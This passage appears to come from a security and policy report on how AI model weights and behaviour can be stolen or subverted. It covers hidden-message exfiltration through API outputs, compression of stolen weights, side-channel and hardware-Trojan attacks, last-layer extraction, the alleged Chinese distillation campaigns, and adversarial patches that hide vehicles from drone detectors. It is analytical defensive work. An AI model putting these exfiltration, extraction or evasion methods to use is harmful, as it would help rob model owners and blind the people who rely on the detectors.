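For text alone, Brown and colleagues put *E* at 240,000 bits, *N* at up to 200,000 accounts and *s* at up to 0.1. At the upper limits, 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 gives 4.8 billion hidden bits a day. At that rate, stealing 2.88 × 10¹³ bits takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With *p* at 0.001, the chance of success is 0.999 to the power of 6,000, or about 0.25%. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes about 188 days and the chance of success rises to 83%.

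A thief can smuggle out far more data through services that send out pictures, speech or video. The table keeps the same assumptions throughout and adds one image, then 30 minutes of speech, then 30 minutes of video per user per day.

| What the service sends | Time at full size | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
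| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, images and speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% |
| Text, images, speech and video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

If *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes, then for small *p* the chance of success is close to *e* raised to the power −*pT*. Because only the product of *p* and *T* matters, shrinking the copy 32-fold helps a thief as much as becoming 32 times harder to notice. A defender could cancel that gain by raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1% to about 3%. The higher detection rate would do little against a theft that takes hours, which is why the type of output matters so much.

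These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the inputs favor the thief. The 200,000 accounts are 0.2% of the assumed users, the most that Brown and colleagues thought an attacker could run without attracting attention. With 2,000 accounts, stealing even the compressed copy through text would take 51 years. The figure of 0.1 for *s* comes from work on text, where researchers have hidden up to five bits per word. For simplicity, Brown and colleagues used the same figure for images, speech and video. A company may also generate its pictures on separate servers that never hold the language model's weights, in which case the text row applies.

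The fixed value of *p* is probably the weakest assumption. An intruder who runs 200,000 accounts and sends billions of hidden bits a day should be easier to notice than one who sends only a few, but the formula gives both the same daily risk of detection. Compressing the weights also takes computing power on the victim's own machines, which a defender might spot. Brown and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. A daily risk of 0.1% means the defender takes about 1,000 days on average to notice. That is plausible for a neglected office network, and Volt Typhoon stayed in a small utility's network for more than 300 days, but an AI company should be watching the servers that hold its main asset more closely.

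In other ways, the model may overstate the defender's security. It assumes that the company inspects every outgoing message and has no spare capacity on its outgoing link. If the company doesn't inspect messages and has capacity to spare, an intruder can send the file directly instead of using hidden messages. Companies can respond by capping outgoing data or by checking that answers match what the AI model should have produced, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes.

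### How far a thief can compress a model

The 188-day figure depends on a copy that still works after being compressed 32-fold. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer bits, which can shrink a model about fourfold with little loss. They rarely go much further because the compressed model has to answer users quickly and accurately. A thief can compress the model further and repair the damage after stealing it.

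Brown and colleagues designed their method around that difference. It divides the weights into short groups, finds a set of typical patterns, and replaces each group with the number of the closest pattern. For example, a group of eight 16-bit weights takes up 128 bits. With 256 patterns, a pattern's number takes up only 8 bits, or one bit per weight. The method then does the same to the errors that remain, up to four times. Whoever receives the copy rebuilds approximate weights from the patterns and trains the model a little more to recover what it lost.

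Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small, freely available Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights. They tested it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. The model scored 56.5% originally and 54.9% after compression to 1.15 bits per weight and repair. At the same size, a model compressed with AQLM, a leading method for models that must be ready to run immediately, did no better than guessing. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of what the developer had used to train the model. The same extra training brought a model with random weights to only 25.6%, so the ability came from the compressed weights and not from the repair.

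The theft calculation assumes that the weights are compressed to 1/32 of their original size, or half a bit per weight. The nearly undamaged version uses 1.15 bits per weight, about 1/14 of the original size. In the test closest to half a bit, at 0.58 bits, the score fell about eight points to 48.4%. Stealing the 1.15-bit version would take 431 days by text, with a 65% chance of success, or less than nine days with images.

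It is unclear how well the method would work on models as large as those that armies and companies use. Brown and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, much worse than the smaller model did. But they repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so it isn't possible to tell whether the worse result came from the model's size or the shorter repair.

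They nevertheless suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. Their evidence is the average difference between the original and rebuilt weights, which stayed very low for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, even at 0.1 bits per weight. That would be a 160-fold reduction, and would cut the time for the text-only theft to about 38 days. But they didn't have the resources to fully test the Llama models on tasks. The low average error suggests the compressed model might still work, but a few badly distorted weights can do a lot of damage, so the 160-fold figure is best treated as a conjecture.

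Other research makes strong compression of mid-sized models more believable. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports compressing LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, to 0.8 bits per weight with a 3.1% drop in accuracy on a set of standard tests. The compressed model also ran faster than the original, so it needed no repair to be useful. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports compression to half a bit per weight, the level used in the theft calculation, with what it calls a tolerable loss of quality. However, LLaMA-2, released in 2023, was trained on much less text per weight than newer models, which may have made it easier to compress.

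These tests also measure fairly simple skills. A state that steals a model to find software flaws needs it to work through hundreds of steps, and small errors can accumulate along the way. Brown and colleagues did not test whether a copy that loses two points on an exam would lose much more on such a task, or whether the thief could recover most of that loss with a longer repair.

Even so, defenders should stop relying on the file's size for protection. Compressed to 1/32 of its size, the 3.6-terabyte file would be about 110 gigabytes, too small to trigger an alarm set for multi-terabyte transfers. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Brown and colleagues were more hopeful about hidden watermarks, which help an owner trace a stolen copy.

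### Weights on a classified network

A classified network has no outside users, so an attacker can't open thousands of accounts. *N* is the number of cleared staff whose accounts the attacker controls. If the attacker controlled ten, extracting the compressed copy as text would take more than 10,000 years. The data would also only have reached a screen inside the network, and someone would still have to carry it out.

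Isolation works well against this method, but it is not always complete. Many secret and top-secret networks automatically test for unintended contact with the internet, and one specialist told RAND that such contacts happened about 300 times a year. Most are presumably short accidents, but an intruder already inside the network could use one. An attacker can also disrupt a vital service in the hope that staff rushing to restore it will connect outside equipment. A headquarters at war would be under more pressure to do that than most offices.

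Malware can also cross an air gap on removable media. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware from a 15-year period that used USB devices to reach isolated networks, and suspected states in every case. Many had operated for years before anyone found them. Nearly half could receive instructions as well as send data out, so the attackers could adjust their plans after they got in. RAND estimated that a standard state operation has a 20–40% chance of crossing an air gap and a top-priority one has a 60–80% chance. Isolation may therefore stop much routine espionage but still fail against an operation that a major power makes a priority.

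Researchers have demonstrated more unusual ways to move data across an air gap, including ultrasound from a computer's speaker and radio signals from its internal cables. These channels are slow, so they are much better suited to stealing passwords and encryption keys than terabytes of weights.

An insider with a storage device is the more practical threat to the weights themselves. The full 3.6-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes two hours to copy at 500 megabytes a second. Compressing it to 110 gigabytes would make the theft quicker and easier to hide, since the copy would take under four minutes and fit on an ordinary memory stick. But to compress it, the insider would have to run a large and unusual job on a network where administrators record what users do.

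People with legitimate copies have leaked important models before. Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in early 2023, and it was circulating freely online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Military staff with security clearances are less likely to do the same, because they have been vetted and could go to prison for it.

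Weights can also be stolen through hardware. A thief may find them on a discarded drive that nobody wiped, and a technician who replaces a faulty part may have a reason to be alone with the server. Attackers can reach technicians through their employers. Yahoo News reported that the planners of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the isolated plant at Natanz. They wanted to get malware in, but an agent with access to the building could also take data out.

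A thief may have to smuggle out much less data to steal a model tuned on military data. If a contractor starts with a model that anyone can download and changes it by adding a small set of extra weights, the thief needs to steal only the extra set, which can be less than 1% of the total, and can download the rest. A version built on a secret commercial model is better protected in this respect, because the extra weights are of little use without the original.

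### Captured devices and side channels

The weights of image-recognition models for small devices take up only megabytes. YOLO11n, a widely used model that finds and labels objects in pictures, is about 10.5 megabytes. A thief can send that over a radio link or copy it to a memory card in seconds, so size doesn't slow theft as it does with a large model.

A small model is protected by the difficulty of reading it from the device. If an army recovers a crashed enemy drone with unencrypted weights, it can copy them from storage. Encryption helps, but the drone has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so the key is usually somewhere in its hardware. Specialist laboratories can attack that hardware by freezing memory chips to preserve their contents, removing a chip's casing, or disturbing its power supply to cause errors they can exploit. RAND estimated the chance of defeating security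 hardware at 20–40% for a standard state operation and 40–60% for a top-priority one.

Those odds are for one operation, but an army that loses drones every week gives its enemy many attempts. If every drone of that type runs the same model, a single success exposes the whole fleet's weights. Giving each drone its own encryption key stops the enemy from using the first drone's key to unlock a second, but by then the enemy already has the model.

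Attackers can use side channels to recover weights without opening the security hardware. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes the clearest demonstration, BarraCUDA. In that attack, researchers targeted a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer of the kind used in robots and drones. They held a probe close to its graphics processor and recorded the electromagnetic signal while the model processed inputs they had chosen. They then guessed values for a weight, predicted how the signal would vary between inputs if each guess were right, and kept the value whose prediction correlated best with the recordings. They repeated this for each weight to recover the model's parameters.

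BarraCUDA is more worrying for military equipment than its requirements suggest. It needed around 15 million recordings over ten days, physical access to the device and prior knowledge of the model's architecture. These conditions would rule out most attackers in an office, but an army with a captured drone has physical access and enough time, can show the camera any picture it likes, and may well find that the model uses a published design.

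Other results are more modest. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes recovering one 32-bit weight from measurements of a chip's power consumption. YOLO11n, by comparison, has about 2.6 million weights. Work on language models that run on small devices, such as *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), has instead dealt with extracting users' prompts and the model's output. For a model in a command vehicle, that could be worse than losing the weights, because the prompts would show what the staff were planning.

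Most of this work requires a probe within centimetres of the chip. *Kraken* (2026) reports the first proof of concept from farther away for a language model, on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The researchers picked up a signal related to the model's work, which is still a long way from recovering billions of weights. They accept that extracting a very large model is hard, but point out that an attacker often needs only some of the weights, as would be the case with a tuned version of a public model.

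Many specialists consider it infeasible to steal the full weights of a large model in a data centre through a side channel, because the channel is too slow. The key that decrypts the weights is a better target because it is much smaller. A common type is 256 bits long, about a hundred-billionth of the size of the 3.6-terabyte model. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. A thief who has the key can decrypt a copy of the weights, but still has to obtain the encrypted copy another way.

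### A chip that transmits its own model

An attacker who can tamper with a device before delivery may be able to steal the model's weights without ever capturing the device. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit secretly added by a chip's designer or manufacturer. The circuit reads the weights from memory and hides them in the device's normal Wi-Fi transmissions. Anyone with a suitable receiver within range, roughly 30–50 metres indoors and over 100 metres outdoors, can collect them.

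Wi-Fi devices send data in short bursts called frames. Each frame starts with a fixed pattern, which an ordinary receiver uses to lock on to the signal and then discards. The Trojan changes each frame's pattern very slightly to encode one byte of the weights. When the device is sending full-sized frames at high speed, a frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds, so the Trojan leaks about 3,105 bytes a second. Leaking one complete copy takes the size of the model in bytes divided by that rate.

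| Model | Purpose | Size | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, reduced precision | Reads handwritten digits | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, full precision | Reads handwritten digits | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finds objects in images | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| DVS128 gesture network | Recognises hand and arm gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifies images | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

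The rate is too low to steal a frontier model, which would take more than 36 years to transmit at full size. But a compact language model with seven billion weights, stored at four bits each, would take about 13 days of continuous transmission.

Radio reception introduces errors, and one wrong bit can change a weight enormously if it falls in the part of the number that sets its scale. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and every stolen model performed as well as the original after one pass. With the weakest signal that still supports fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, and every model except the reduced-precision LeNet-5 lost accuracy sharply. The Trojan sends the weights repeatedly, so the eavesdropper can record several copies and take the majority value for each bit. Nine copies were enough to restore all the models, though sending nine copies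 of MobileNetV3-Large takes nearly 18 hours.

The owner would have trouble noticing the Trojan. It added about 1% to the transmitter's logic, had no appreciable effect on power consumption, and left normal Wi-Fi reception unchanged. Most methods of finding a Trojan need either the chip's design files or a chip known to be clean, and a buyer rarely has either. A detector trained on examples of known covert channels can recognise this one, but Barbaza and colleagues expect that a new design could evade the detector.

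Their prototype's board was too small to hold an AI chip, so they supplied the weights from outside. The experiment tested the radio half of the attack thoroughly, but not whether a Trojan could read weights out of a working AI processor. They argue that building such a Trojan would be straightforward for a company that designs or makes the whole chip. That is plausible, but the company would also have to get the chip into the right product, and the eavesdropper would need to know the model's architecture.

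The attack seems better suited to industrial equipment than to drones. A sensor in a factory or substation may stay in one place and transmit over Wi-Fi for years, so someone in a van outside could collect as many copies as necessary. A military drone moves, may keep radio silence, and often uses a different kind of radio. Barbaza and colleagues demonstrated the method only on Wi-Fi, though they expect it to work with Bluetooth and ZigBee, which also begin each transmission with a known pattern. An enemy who wants a drone's model would probably find it easier to recover it from a crashed drone.

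## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can't reach a model's weights may still be able to send it questions and learn from the answers. Extraction uses the model's outputs to calculate its weights, while distillation uses its answers to train a different model. Researchers have extracted only a small part of any large commercial model. Distillation has become an ordinary way to build AI and a source of conflict between the American and Chinese governments.

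### Recovering the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known extraction, which recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The attack no longer works because providers have since changed the features it relied on.

A language model's last step is to give every token in its vocabulary a score, which it then converts into a probability. Just before that, it has reduced the text *x* to a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*x*). The last layer is a table of weights, *W*, with a row for each of the *l* tokens and a column for each of the *h* numbers:

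scores = *W* × *g*(*x*)

The vocabulary is much larger than the list. In the biggest version of the original LLaMA, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 8,192.

The scores therefore can't vary freely. Suppose a toy model has five tokens and *h* is 2. Its five scores for any text are a mixture of the same two columns of *W*, and only the proportions change. After an outsider has seen the scores for two texts, the scores for a third will almost always be a combination of the first two. In general, new sets of scores stop adding information after *h* sets.

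The same data also reveal the layer. If *Q* is a table of many sets of scores side by side, and *H* is the matching table of hidden lists, then

*Q* = *W* × *H*

The columns of *Q* are all mixtures of the columns of *W*, so an attacker who breaks *Q* into its independent components gets *W* × *G*, which is the model's last layer with its columns mixed together by an unknown *h*-by-*h* table *G*. Rounding errors make the components harder to count, but Carlini and colleagues got *h* right or missed by one on five of six openly available models. OpenAI, which had given permission for the attack, confirmed the sizes they found for its models. Carlini and colleagues also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but kept the number secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

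No commercial service displayed all the scores, but some showed probabilities for the most likely tokens and also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could combine the two features to work out the remaining scores. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One suggested fix was to stop customers from using both features in the same query, which would make the attack cost about ten times as much.

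The last layer of the largest LLaMA holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Earlier layers contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, so the same algebra doesn't work on them, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer. Other researchers had extracted whole networks, but only small ones with a simple design.

### Training a new model on the answers

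Distillation once meant training a "student" model to match a "teacher" model's full list of probabilities. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the term now also covers training on the teacher's written answers, or using the teacher to grade the student's work. A developer needs only an account and many good questions to do either.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

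Larger projects use the teacher at several stages. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses: writing new training material, supplying step-by-step reasoning, removing errors from existing data, and judging a student's attempts at hard problems. Judging is especially valuable for long tasks. A developer can easily check a sum, but needs a strong model to judge whether a student has correctly converted an entire program into another programming language.

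Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. Elon Musk testified in a 2026 trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. The American complaint is about developers who use false accounts or resellers to get around a provider's terms and its ban on Chinese customers.

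### The alleged campaigns

The most detailed company report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic said three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic believed it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
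| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents that write code and use tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in DeepSeek's case, details it traced to particular researchers. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, but the evidence it describes is specific.

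CNAS cites an outside estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research group, thought DeepSeek had used to fine-tune its R1 model. Even a third of the total would be 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, not larger "by orders of magnitude" as CNAS concludes. If all exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek got about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 figure, while MiniMax got more than 120 billion. The detected traffic is therefore much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have used other providers or gone unnoticed.

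The US government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development. The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide where a request comes from, and shared bulk subscriptions among teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into acting as though it were a MiniMax product.

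The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts and usage, share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an altered answer might show less reasoning or use a different but still correct line of reasoning. The provider would not tell the customer about the change, because the customer could then switch accounts.

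The advisory gets some details wrong. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was out by mid-2025. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Several companies' own records support the main charge, but these errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied what. As SecureWorld points out, the agencies were also making an inference when they wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and they did not allege that it directed them.

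### China's reply and the size of the effect

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson, who had not read the reports, credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Moonshot had already denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

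The ministry's point about common practice is fair, but it doesn't address the charge about false accounts. The two sides were a little closer in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

The share of China's progress that comes from distillation is harder to establish. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, argued to a House committee that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and that independent innovation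 would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. But a persistent chip shortage could also produce a steady lag, as could Chinese companies reproducing published research a few months after it appears. Mahmood, who works at a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, conceded that the effect of distillation was hard to estimate.

Properly measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that no outsider has the model or the data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a company's decision to use its limited computing power on profitable skills. CNAS still thinks distillation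 matters a great deal, because well-run companies wouldn't invest so much in it if it didn't work. That is a good reason to believe distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much of the progress comes from it.

### What a distilled copy lacks

The student has its own weights and often a different architecture. Training pushes its answers towards the teacher's on the questions the developer asked, but doesn't guarantee that they will match on other questions. The student also tends to lose the teacher's safeguards.

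Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which means doing a task as well as the target, from fidelity, which means giving the same output as the target on every input. Distillation mostly aims for accuracy. But an enemy who wants to know which lorries a recognition model misses needs fidelity. Suppose the target and the copy each label 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If their mistakes fell independently, only about ten of the target's 100 mistakes would also appear in the copy. The real overlap is probably larger, because a blurred picture is hard for any model and a student learns some of its teacher's mistakes. Even so, the copy gives an enemy a list of guesses that it still has to check. (Such guesses can be good enough for preparing deceptive inputs.)

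A foreign army that wants only a model's abilities has less to worry about. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a paper from a Chinese military intelligence and cyber unit. The researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. Some other examples in the report, such as shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, may be ordinary compression of a developer's own model.

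### When few people can query the model

A model on a classified network or in a plant has no public sign-up page, so a foreign state can't open 24,000 accounts, but it could take over one. At 500 questions a day, that account would need 300 days to match DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges and almost 88 years to match all 16 million. The attacker would also have to get the answers out of the network. Copying a broad language model this way is impractical, but an attacker who only wanted to copy how the model handles one narrow matter, such as summarising reports about a particular border, would need far fewer questions.

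A contractor is a better source of a model's answers. People who test or tune a model run it on thousands of examples as part of their job, so heavy use doesn't look suspicious, and they may keep the results on their own company's computers. If a supplier sells the same model to many industrial plants, a foreign government could buy a copy through a front company and query it for as long as it likes.

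The easiest substitute for a commercial language model used by the military is its public version. Ordinary customers can use models with the same names as those on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. An adversary can study how the public version handles contradictory reports, which errors it repeats, and how readily it accepts what a document says, without going near a military network. If the military has built on an open-weight model, the adversary can also download that model's weights.

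The military version of a model may be older than the public one, have different instructions and safeguards, draw on classified documents, or have had further training. An adversary can't tell from outside which weaknesses the two versions share. Broad patterns of behavior seem more likely to carry over than the exact response to a particular sentence, so the public version is most useful for finding weaknesses that appear across many wordings of a prompt.

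Lightly tuning a public model can also make extraction easier. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a private last layer attached to a public model. The attacker can calculate *g*(*x*) from the public model, so only *W* is unknown. Suppose a contractor takes a public image model that reduces each picture to 1,000 numbers and trains only a new last layer with 20 military labels. That layer has 20,000 weights, but each picture supplies 20 equations, one per label, so about 1,000 well-chosen pictures would be enough in principle. The attack requires precise scores for every label. If the system shows its operators only the top label and a rounded score, the attacker needs many more queries and recovers the weights less accurately.

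### Defences and patient attackers

Providers check customers' identities, but a transfer station sells access through accounts that have already passed the check. CNAS found a reseller of Claude access with more than 50,000 transactions, and a relay company that lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses. Cloud companies also sell access to the models. Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' questions and answers with the developer, so the developer may not be able to see who is asking what.

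Rate limits do little when an attacker has enough accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an office worker asking 20 questions a day would reach in seven weeks. A limit low enough to stop the attacker would drive away ordinary customers. A provider can instead count similar queries across all its accounts, but storing and comparing everyone's questions is a privacy problem.

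Detecting patterns works better, because no reseller can hide the question itself from the company that runs the model. In an example from Anthropic, a request for expert data analysis looked harmless until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A patient attacker can vary the wording, slow down, divide the work among several providers so that none sees the whole campaign, and mix in other customers' traffic, as one network of more than 20,000 accounts did. Providers could share what they find, but CNAS reports that uncertainty over competition and privacy law slows such cooperation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, another policy institute, adds that the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the rules, so detection without penalties is unlikely to deter them.

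Providers can also reveal less, and many hide a model's full reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how attackers try to draw it out anyway. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Providers can't hide the answers themselves, because customers pay for them, and the answers are often good enough to train on.

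Secretly worsening the answers, as the agencies recommend, would be risky on a military network because a false alarm could leave an intelligence officer with a poorer summary and no warning. Administrators of such a network have better options, since they can see all the traffic, trace each account to a known person, and set a daily cap on use that would inconvenience few people. These measures can protect what is particular to the military's version of the model, such as its tuning and instructions, but the adversary can still study whatever that version shares with the public one.

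## Deceiving a model with crafted inputs

An adversary with no access to the computer running a model still controls some of the model's inputs. The crew of a missile launcher chooses how to cover it, and a radio operator who expects eavesdroppers chooses what to say. Armies have long used camouflage and false messages, but a deception aimed at a model doesn't have to fool a person.

### How small changes add up

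The error that a developer reduces in training, by adjusting the weights *w*, is called the loss, *L*. It compares the output with the right answer, *t*. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change to the input, *δ*, that raises the loss:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*, *w*), *t*), with every number in *δ* between −*ε* and +*ε*

The limit *ε* keeps the change small, perhaps a few of a pixel's 256 brightness levels. If the model now gives a wrong answer, *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example.

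Suppose a drone's model correctly labels a launcher with a score of 0.83, and the system passes on only detections above 0.6. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score, the picture consists of a million numbers, and moving any one of them by one brightness step changes the loss by a millionth. If an attacker moves every number one step in whichever direction increases the loss, the loss rises by 1. This divides the score by about 2.72, to 0.31, so the launcher disappears from the commander's map. A person would see no difference in the picture. If the attacker moved each number in a random direction instead, the score would hardly change because the effects would nearly cancel out. Real models are less uniform, but the example shows why the attacker's main problem is finding the right direction for each number.

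### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate those directions using the same method developers use in training, except that the attacker adjusts the picture instead of the model.

An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the directions by trial and error. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this on a standard image classifier in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. When the classifier returned its scores, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and typically took about 11,550 queries. When it returned only its top label, the success rate fell to 90% and the attack typically took 2.7 million queries. At 500 queries a day from one hijacked account, the first attack would take about 23 days and the second almost 15 years. Hiding the scores is a simple and useful precaution, but it does nothing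 against an attacker who can develop the inputs without querying the model.

That attacker prepares the input on a surrogate model, such as a distilled copy or a public model that does the same job, and hopes it also fools the target. This often works because models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. An attacker can make success more likely by designing one pattern against several models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a vehicle camouflage made this way. On a 1:18 scale model car, it succeeded 66%, 73% and 71% of the time against three families of detector.

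An attacker who works on a surrogate model can't tell which patterns will fail until a real drone flies over. Stealing the weights makes deception easier mainly because the thief can discard those patterns beforehand, without sending any queries.

### From the screen to the roof of a car

Outside a laboratory, an attacker can't adjust every pixel, so they usually use a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small area but can look as strange as they like. The patch has to work after it is printed and as the distance, angle and light change, so researchers design it against many simulated views.

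Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied patches meant to hide cars from detectors viewing them from above. They assumed an attacker with full access to the detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv3 that they had tuned on overhead photographs. One patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, went on the car's roof, and another was a set of strips laid on the ground around the car. The cameras were either about 40 metres up or on a drone at 60 metres.

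The table gives the detector's average score for a patched car as a share of its score for the same car without a patch. The last column multiplies that share by the imaginary launcher's score of 0.83.

| Pattern and camera height | Share of the normal score that remained | What 0.83 would become |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof, 40 m | 20–34% | 0.16–0.28 |
| Around the car, 40 m | 43–75% | 0.36–0.62 |
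| On the roof, 60 m | 21–75% | 0.17–0.62 |

The score would drop well below the 0.6 threshold in most of these conditions, but where the attack worked least well, it would stay just above and the drone would still report the launcher. Results varied a lot between cars and between sun and shade.

In digital tests, where the researchers pasted the patterns into photographs, the strips had lowered the score by 86% and the roof pattern by 73%. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips did worse outdoors because small errors in placement spoil them, while a roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view. An army that tested its detector only on a computer would have prepared for the strips, even though the roof pattern was the greater threat outdoors.

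The field results warrant caution because they compare patched cars with bare ones, which doesn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the roof. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced the detector's accuracy from 56% to 20%, and the crafted one reduced it to 6%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from covering the roof at all, although the crafted pattern lowered the detector's confidence much more than the random one did. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and Woo and Lee's table of field results cites a 2022 study by Du, Chen and colleagues, so the measurements may be several years old too.

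### Distance, angle and sensor

Tests on person detectors give more detail about distance, but only at short range. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes tests of 30 patches in which the detector's accuracy rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), the patch worked best at 1–1.5 metres and from straight ahead, and still worked acceptably from 30 degrees to either side. The effect declines unevenly with distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports large spikes at some distances, perhaps because of lighting or the camera.

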